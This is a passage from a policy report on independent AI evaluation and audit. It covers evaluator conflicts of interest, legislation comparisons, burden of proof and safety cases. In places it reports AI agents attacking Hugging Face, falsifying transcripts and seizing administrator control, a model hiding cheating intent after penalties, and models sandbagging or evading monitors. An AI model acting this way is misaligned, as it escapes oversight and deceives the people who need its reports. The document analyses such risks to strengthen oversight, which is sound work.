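METR tests models, reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents, and what it learns in one role helps in the others. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its argument about the risks of automating AI research. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. In a 2025 trial, for example, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools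 had made them 19% slower. A reviewer that hadn't done this research might have accepted the survey.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore gives less support to a similar argument made before release.

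METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows the conflict most clearly. METR (2026) published an evaluation of the model on 26 June, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the text. METR then helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, which involved the same model. An investigator might reasonably ask whether the June evaluation should have revealed the danger. METR did not have to answer that question because the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, but if somebody does ask it, another organisation should answer.

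Repeated reviews create a milder problem, because when a company revises a report after a reviewer's comments, the second review partly judges how well the company followed the reviewer's own advice. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and wrote two reviews of the section on automated research, one of which allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In each case METR published both reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences. This takes little work and lets readers see whether METR's opinion changed because Anthropic had added evidence or only because Anthropic had softened a claim.

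Readers can't make this comparison when the advice is private. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR produced a private report for each of the four companies in that study. It also privately gave OpenAI detailed findings about OpenAI's monitoring, and the two plan another test. If that test assesses fixes that METR suggested, METR should disclose this and let a different team design some of the attacks. METR did publish a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's tests of the gpt-oss models and of how OpenAI responded, so such disclosure is possible.

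When an evaluator holds several roles, a company also has more ways to punish it, since the evaluator could lose its next evaluation after a harsh investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and for narrowing the alignment assessment that METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges the narrower scope. The article does not show that OpenAI was punishing METR for its earlier work.

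### Goodfire as assessor and supplier

Goodfire is further from the usual idea of an auditor. It sells a platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents Goodfire as one of four assessors, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role in debugging training runs looks much like contract work.

The potential gain is large. A model might recognise a test without any mention of this in its written reasoning, but signs of it might still be visible in the model's internal activity. If Goodfire finds such signs during training, OpenAI can change the training before finishing the model. An auditor who arrived afterwards could report the problem, but only after the easiest time to fix it had passed.

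Goodfire has competing commercial interests. It announced that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in an early funding round. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) put the company's value at $1.25 billion in February. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that the company it assesses may be a future buyer.

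A technical form of self-review would remain even if Goodfire had no financial interest. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote down an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. If OpenAI used Goodfire's detector, which reads a model's internal activity, to decide how to train a model, the training might likewise remove the signal without removing the behaviour. A clean reading from the same detector would then be weak evidence that the finished model was safe.

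OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure and cooling-off periods, but neither can solve this problem. OpenAI would need to keep some detectors out of training and let another organisation use them on the finished model. Goodfire could still publish useful research about the run, but readers should treat it as a supplier's account of its own work.

Transluce has a smaller conflict of the same kind. It offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If any of the OpenAI tests in its pilot used Docent, Transluce would be reviewing its own product and should leave that part to someone else.

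### Public institutes with government departments above them

A government institute doesn't need to sell anything to the companies it tests, and it can draw on secret intelligence about hackers or weapons. But its parent department may have other goals for the industry. The UK's AISI, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for AI policy and attracting AI investment. In 2025, the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI agreement covered possible investment in British infrastructure as well as research with AISI.

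AISI also has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a company that disliked its findings could refuse access next time. It has still published unwelcome results, such as Astra's attacks outside the permitted scope. This suggests its staff can report freely at least some of the time, but it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major investment.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. The department promotes American technology, and CAISI evaluates foreign competitors' models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and the Commerce Secretary used the findings to argue against relying on foreign AI. Even if all its figures are right, CAISI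 could face more pressure to publish a bad result for DeepSeek than for an American company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so outsiders can at least repeat such tests.

A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would make CAISI the main body that licenses independent evaluators, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If CAISI continued to test models itself, it would license organisations whose results might contradict its own, and it could treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would give licensing to the Department of Commerce and ask CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Because CAISI is part of that department, the department would still oversee the standards, the government's own tests and the independent evaluators.

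The EU AI Office combines even more functions. It belongs to the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and fine their providers. The office organised the drafting of a code of practice for those providers, though independent experts wrote the text, and it supports the development of European AI. Under this arrangement, a company can't end an evaluation simply by withdrawing an invitation. But it also gives the Commission a reason not to admit that a test was flawed, since that could mean admitting that a fine was unjustified. Outsiders can make some of these judgements, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation and companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

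The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided its functions in 1974 and gave regulation to what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government could similarly make an AI testing institute more independent by giving it its own budget and a director whom the ministry can't easily dismiss, while preserving the institute's access to government intelligence.

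### Separate roles in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The developer states what the product protects and against which threats. An accredited laboratory examines the design and tests the product. A national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

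The certifier doesn't have to repeat every test, because it can question the laboratory and read its evidence. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates within agreed limits, so companies don't need a separate evaluation in each country. Laboratories can often help developers prepare their documents, but the schemes generally require different staff to do the evaluation. The developer still usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a commercial incentive to please the developer even though their roles are separate.

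A second check does not catch everything either. In 2017, researchers found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Chips containing the library had passed Common Criteria certification. The laboratory and the certifier were separate from Infineon, but both had missed the flaw. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

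The scheme would also be slow for AI. An evaluation can take many months, and the certificate covers a particular version of the product. The certifier's review of another body's tests is the useful part to copy. An AI certifier could examine an evaluator's methods and logs without receiving its own copy of the model's weights.

### Delegated authority and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation separates these roles much less. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers to do some certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, employees checked whether the company's own designs met federal rules. They knew the aircraft better than most government engineers did, and their work let the FAA concentrate on the decisions it thought most important.

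Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA had delegated much of the system's assessment to Boeing.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an inquiry by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS was scattered across many documents and that the FAA did not fully understand the system. In its view, better-informed FAA staff would probably have required further analysis. Fewer than 50 people in the responsible FAA office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under the delegation.

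A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

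The FAA delegated aircraft certification work to manufacturers' employees, who had the necessary knowledge, but the agency no longer knew enough to check them. In late 2020, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over it, including by requiring the agency to approve the employees manufacturers select. An AI regulator that relied on a company's own safety staff would need similar control over appointments, direct contact with those staff, and enough engineers of its own to recognise an incomplete answer.

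### What full separation costs

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's system, so the estimate may be high, but no AI regulator has nearly that many staff. Separating the roles also creates more work for the company. If an evaluator, an auditor and an investigator each needed three weeks to learn its systems, its engineers would have to help with nine weeks of learning instead of three.

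Some knowledge would disappear at each handover. An evaluator may remember that a model behaved oddly in a test left out of the report, but an investigator from another organisation would know only what the evaluator had recorded. Complete logs would help, and so would interviews with the earlier team, which need not have any control over the new findings.

Leaks also become more likely as more organisations hold secrets. If each organisation had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among five would be about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). However, not all of them need the same secrets. An auditor checking whether a company ran every planned test may need its logs but not its model weights.

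The most easily missed drawback of dividing the work among evaluators is that a risk can fall outside every evaluator's remit. One might find a model safe in a chat window and another might approve the software that lets it use tools, while nobody tests the two together. Brundage and colleagues warn of similar errors when an auditor examines a company's main product but not a more dangerous internal version, or its public API but not the storage of its weights. They would make one lead auditor responsible for combining the specialists' work. That auditor doesn't have to perform the tests, but needs the authority to order a test that no specialist's contract includes.

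## Which duties do current laws and pledges give to each party?

A company can give a lead auditor that authority in one contract and leave it out of the next. A law could make it permanent, but few laws on AI testing do. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission test a general-purpose model even if the provider objects. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. California and Connecticut set conditions for assessors without requiring any company to hire one.

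The table compares these laws with two federal proposals and the voluntary White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

| Text and status | Outside assessment | Who chooses and pays | Access, and who sees the results | Legal consequences | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) and its Code of Practice (voluntary) | Act: none required, but the Commission can evaluate a model. Code: external evaluators, with two exceptions | Provider chooses under the Code; Commission chooses for its own evaluations | Commission can demand access, including to source code, and receives risk reports from providers that signed the Code | Provider: fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Provider's duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
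| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yearly audit of each large developer's compliance | Developer chooses and may pay | Auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary; state and public get a redacted report | Developer: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | None required; the state designates IVOs and registers AI auditors | Assessed company may choose and pay | Left to contract; IVO reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm; an IVO can lose its designation | IVO criteria due by January 2028; registration of auditors by 2029 |
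| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | None required; pilot with up to five IVOs | Company chooses an approved IVO; payer not specified | Each IVO sets its own process and shares data with the state | Verification is admissible in some private lawsuits | October 2027 to March 2031 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly audits of large developers; assessments of very large ones every six months | Very large developers would use IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce | State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not law |
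| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Audits of large developers twice a year | Developer would hire an IVO licensed by CAISI | Developers would publish safety reports and report accidents to CAISI | IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct | Not law |
| White House Accord (pledge) | External auditor | No outside body has legal power to choose | No enforceable right of access | None directly | Signed September 2026 |

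The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the earlier federal draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Some sources call it the FRONTIER AI Act, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the shorter name. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to committee, and in October a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues still listed it only as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

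### Europe: self-evaluation with a public check

The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for evaluation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing, so a provider that did all the testing itself could comply.

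The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is stricter. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been assessed. They can also go without an outside evaluator if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

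Both exceptions are reasonable, but they depend on the provider's conduct. The provider makes the safety comparison, largely from its own tests. It also writes the terms of the public call for evaluators. Because so few evaluators are available, a short deadline or harsh limits on publication could leave the provider with no applicants.

The Commission's power to run its own evaluations partly guards against this. It can use this power when the provider's documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. But these conditions don't make outside evaluation routine.

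### A duty to undergo an audit, or a licence to perform one

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual outside audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

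Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires an independent audit.

However, SB 315 requires an outside auditor but not an outside evaluator. The developer must describe its approach to third-party testing and state how far third parties were involved in assessing each new model, but it could truthfully report that they weren't involved.

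The auditor also judges a company largely against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test for biological weapons before every release, but skips one test. A second promises only internal tests and carries them all out. The auditor would report a departure by the first company and none by the second, even if the first had commissioned far more outside testing. Because the frameworks are public, critics can at least point out that the second company promised too little.

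The federal texts go further on this point. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes IVOs that would assess adequacy as well as compliance with the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, as BillTrack50 summarises it, large developers undergo audits of compliance with their frameworks, and only very large ones undergo IVO assessments of whether those frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. An IVO could therefore find a company's framework inadequate even if the company complies with it.

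California has started with rules for the assessors instead. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation can gain or lose designation as an IVO. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system.

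The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. It requires people and organisations that offer or conduct AI audits to register with the state, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a lot to spend on supervising voluntary audits unless a law later makes them mandatory. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

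That order has some advantages. If a state required audits before it could recognise competent auditors, companies could satisfy the law by hiring weak ones. Illinois has taken this risk. It requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts on frontier AI safety, but no public body has to approve them before they start.

Connecticut's pilot gives assessors the most freedom. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the official form of HB 5222, each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five applicants. Fathom, a donor-funded non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, describes this as the state setting safety goals and independent organisations developing the technical criteria, but the statute also leaves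 it to applicants to propose the acceptable level of risk. An IVO that set an easy standard could attract more customers, so the strength of the standards depends heavily on how carefully the department reviews the applications.

The department can withdraw its approval if a verified model causes the harm the IVO was checking for and this exposes a material weakness in the IVO's methods. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then it may have data on how many companies took part, but probably very little on whether verification prevented serious accidents.

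### Independence rules that leave the company paying

No enacted American law stops the assessed company from choosing and paying its assessor. Illinois bars an audit if either side has a financial interest in the other, and California requires IVOs to be independent of the companies they assess in operations and management. Both states let the company pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over a critical report.

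The Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly includes shares, but it can't include every payment, because the Act expressly allows the audit fee. A court may have to decide whether it includes a large joint business, such as Anthropic's partnership with Accenture.

Illinois already has part of a system for paying auditors through a separate body. From 2027, each large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the state's cost of administering the Act. The state's emergency management agency collects the money. The legislature could amend the Act to add auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors, which would not require a new system for charging the companies.

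The company also keeps some control over what the auditor takes away and who reads the result. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. If the company and the auditor disagree about which materials are "reasonably necessary", the Act names nobody to settle the dispute quickly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends an arbitration authority for such disputes. It also recommends letting an evaluator report that it lacked enough evidence, so that a company couldn't gain by withholding evidence.

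Even the state receives only a redacted copy of the Illinois report. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and five years after that. METR and Redwood had no comparable right in their summer pilot at OpenAI. An investigator who later wanted to know what the auditor found could also ask for the full report.

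### Benefits for verified companies and protection for assessors

As an incentive to join its voluntary scheme, Connecticut makes evidence that an IVO verified a model admissible when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage. The verification must have covered the harm at issue. If an IVO had verified a chatbot for safe medical advice, for example, the company could cite this if a patient sued over injury from bad advice, but not if someone sued over property damage. The evidence isn't admissible in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, so verification would be no defence in a Connecticut case like California's against OpenAI.

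The evidence doesn't guarantee that the company will win, though a state-approved verification might impress a jury. The provision doesn't apply to a company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. The benefit is therefore worth most to a company that expects private lawsuits over common accidents. It gives a company much less reason to test for catastrophes, because the company might be unable to pay the damages anyway.

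California's rule is broader but weaker. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, while the victim could argue that the company knew of the danger from the audit. A company that expects an audit to find problems might decide it is safer not to have one, which is one drawback of rewarding audits without requiring them.

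Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft Great American AI Act would instead protect the assessor, making independent verification organisations (IVOs) immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The argument for immunity is that one catastrophe could cause billions of dollars of damage, and few small organisations would assess frontier models if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. Immunity could also make auditors more willing to go beyond yes-or-no questions.

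Immunity also reduces what an evaluator stands to lose by being careless. In the invented example earlier, leniency was profitable unless the chance of exposure was at least 24%. If damages made up $6 million of the evaluator's $10 million loss and the law removed them, that threshold would rise to 60%. Wilful misconduct would still be punishable, but a victim would struggle to prove that an evaluator who stopped testing early was more than careless.

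If one law combined the Connecticut benefit with immunity for assessors, a victim could fail to recover damages from either the company or the IVO. The company would cite the verification in its defence, and the IVO would owe nothing even if it had done the verification badly. A legislature could avoid this by protecting assessors only up to a fixed sum, or only when they had followed an approved plan.

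### No duties for the host

The laws of the EU, Illinois and Connecticut, and California's SB 813, give duties to providers, assessors or public agencies, but none to the host as such. A company that runs the computers for someone else's test doesn't have to check that the environment is sealed, keep logs where the model can't alter them or warn outsiders of an attack, unless a contract or another law requires it.

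Several provisions set related security duties. The EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for a model's physical infrastructure, but makes the provider responsible for it. Illinois developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, which would include weights on another company's servers. In California, an IVO can lose its designation for lapses in cybersecurity, and the EU Code calls for external evaluators to have suitable information security. These rules mainly guard against theft of models and secrets, rather than harm by models to outsiders, which was the danger in the summer's incidents.

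Illinois's rules have another gap. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can send a dangerous unreleased model to an outside host without first publishing a transparency report. The exemption makes sense because companies would otherwise have to announce secret models to get them tested, but it applies even if the host has no experience containing such a model.

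The rules on reporting incidents would often miss a breakout too. In Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- a theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

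Anthropic's three incidents in Irregular's test environment would probably not have qualified. They caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, and by Anthropic's account they resulted from a misunderstanding about the network. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts, so the attack on Hugging Face might fall under the fourth heading, but lawyers could dispute whether it increased catastrophic risk enough. In both cases, the developer would hold any duty to report under this Act, and Irregular would have had none.

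Hosts do have duties under general law. The EU's NIS2 Directive, for example, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. But it doesn't require anyone to test whether the environment is sealed before a model starts running. The simplest fix would be to extend incident reporting to whoever runs a dangerous test, and to count unauthorised access to an outsider's systems as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

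The federal bill may not fill this gap. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), frontier developers have duties to publish and to report incidents, and very large ones must undergo IVO assessment.

### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory evaluation doubt that companies will choose strict scrutiny voluntarily. In comments collected in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the trade union federation AFL-CIO called voluntary evaluation insufficient, and another commenter argued that markets, if they have any effect, probably encourage lax audits. The research organisation GovAI wanted third-party audits of foundation models before and after deployment. NTIA concluded that requirements, where warranted, would provide a check on false claims and risky AI.

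Opponents replied that the field wasn't ready. The technology association TechNet thought it premature to require independent audits, and a human resources association pointed out that there were no mature, accepted standards for testing AI for bias. The objection still has merit, because the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires audits to follow were written for other subjects and don't specify how to test a model for deception. An auditor can more easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which may be why Illinois began there. Requiring auditors to judge whether those tests were good enough would be more useful, but it would also show how little evaluators agree on.

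Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the companies now covered. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Brundage and colleagues suggest a minimum of $1 million for a moderately thorough audit, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. The same expense could ruin a small firm, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the FRONTIER Act's high thresholds on the ground that they spare smaller innovators (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

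NTIA also listed ways to reduce the cost, such as building on internal reviews and letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without receiving all of it.

Illinois's low penalties make its audit duty less compulsory than it looks. A developer that skipped its first audit would be fined at most $1 million, about what a moderately thorough audit might cost. A second violation could cost $3 million, and the bad publicity might cost more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover would be $600 million. Only the FRONTIER Act and EU fines seem large enough to influence a leading developer on their own.

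Fathom proposes voluntary verification that gives companies a seal of approval and help in court, which it calls an alternative to both "command and control" regulation and self-policing. This avoids forcing immature methods on everyone, and the Connecticut pilot should show whether companies want the benefits. But the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to pass. Some businesses object even to the voluntary version. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, lists the pilot as a source of uncertainty for developers.

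Kalkar and colleagues object that legislators are requiring assessment of the wrong things. Most of the American legislative texts concentrate on frontier models and catastrophes, while many people will meet AI through an employer or a public service. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent assessment. This is a good argument for additional rules on high-risk uses, but it doesn't weaken the case for auditing frontier developers, because an employer's test of a hiring tool won't show whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon.

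The largest developers no longer all oppose legal requirements. In its comments to NTIA, OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for some issues, including testing before deployment. By 2026, according to the Daily Herald, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Most of the summer's incidents became public only after the bill had passed, so they can't explain this support. The companies may have changed their minds about the risks, and they may also have noticed that the audit costs them little, applies equally to their competitors and lets them choose the auditor.

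Industry and its critics disagree more sharply about who should write the rules. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard instead of 50 state ones, and the earlier draft would override some state laws on AI. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Republican congressman Chip Roy called this a "non-starter". In preparation for a compromise, Illinois lets a developer satisfy much of its law by following a designated federal one, provided that the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. That condition would no longer matter if Congress overrode the Illinois Act altogether.

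The Accord is currently the only one of these American arrangements under which the leading companies have agreed to outside auditing. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. A signatory that falsely told customers it was keeping the Accord might still face a claim similar to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is partly about allegedly misleading statements on safety. A company that quietly let the pledge lapse would be much harder to sue.

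## Who must prove what, and how can each part of the burden be assigned?

Anyone who sues an AI company normally has to prove that it did something wrong. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Florida's attorney general wants a court to put OpenAI in a similar position. He has asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

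A rule on the burden of proof has to settle who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens while it is missing. The last point matters a great deal in AI because evidence about a new model is nearly always incomplete.

### Decisions without enough evidence

Suppose experts see a 10% chance that a new model could help amateurs build a dangerous weapon. If the model has this ability, a weak test would reveal it half the time and a thorough test 95% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 5.3% with the weak test and about 0.6% with the thorough one.

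If the provider has to show that the chance is below 1%, it can release the model only after a clean result on the thorough test. If critics have to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the provider can release it after a clean result on either test, or without any test, because 10% is already well below 50%. The second rule therefore gives the provider no reason to pay for a thorough test, and some reason to avoid one.

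If only the weak test exists, the first rule also blocks the nine out of ten such models that are harmless. That is reasonable when the possible harm is enormous or irreversible, but not when the worst outcome is a bad film recommendation. thezvi similarly accepts some damage from training accidents if OpenAI could afford to pay for it and did pay, but treats damage without a clear limit differently.

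Leading companies already accept part of this burden in their own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs sufficient safeguards during development. But OpenAI has to prove only to itself that it has met these requirements. Its leadership decides what is sufficient and can reject its safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

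Anthropic has sketched hypothetical safety cases in which missing evidence counts against the developer. A model reaches the danger threshold when its developers can't rule out a catastrophic capability, even though the model may lack it. The developers in this scenario also can't rule out that the model could deliberately do badly on tests, so a low score proves little and they need another kind of evidence.

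Whoever measures a model's capability can influence when the burden of proof begins. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. The levels would be based on a combination of evaluations, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels.

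### The provider writes the case and others attack it

A safety case presents the provider's proof in a form that others can challenge. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and argue that they could help both governments and companies that regulate themselves. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, "defensible" arguments, and an argument can hardly be called defensible until someone has tried to refute it.

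Suppose a company claims that a training run won't harm outsiders. It might support this with three narrower claims: the model can't reach the internet, a monitor would notice if it tried, and staff would stop the run in time. If each safeguard failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in a thousand. A critic could test these claims by attacking the network barrier, feeding the monitor disguised attacks, or setting off an alert at three in the morning. But the assumption that the safeguards fail independently might be the best one to challenge. OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of an internal service in July, and a model with that kind of control might defeat the network barrier and the monitor at once.

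On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It expects difficulty in making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

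1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for gaps and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
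4. During the run, each priority alert has a deadline. If nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.
6. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

The people with vetoes are all senior managers, and whoever writes the dissent works with the team whose run the dissent could delay. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thinks even the full list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because a list of known dangers can leave out the one that matters. He still considers the full list far better than current practice.

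How the company treats its safety staff also affects how freely employees will dissent. On 1 October, three days after the guidelines appeared, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they followed the rules of the time, and that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while that investigation was under way. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but either way employees need clear written rules on what they can tell an outside reviewer,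 because without them careful employees will say nothing.

### How much can an outsider check?

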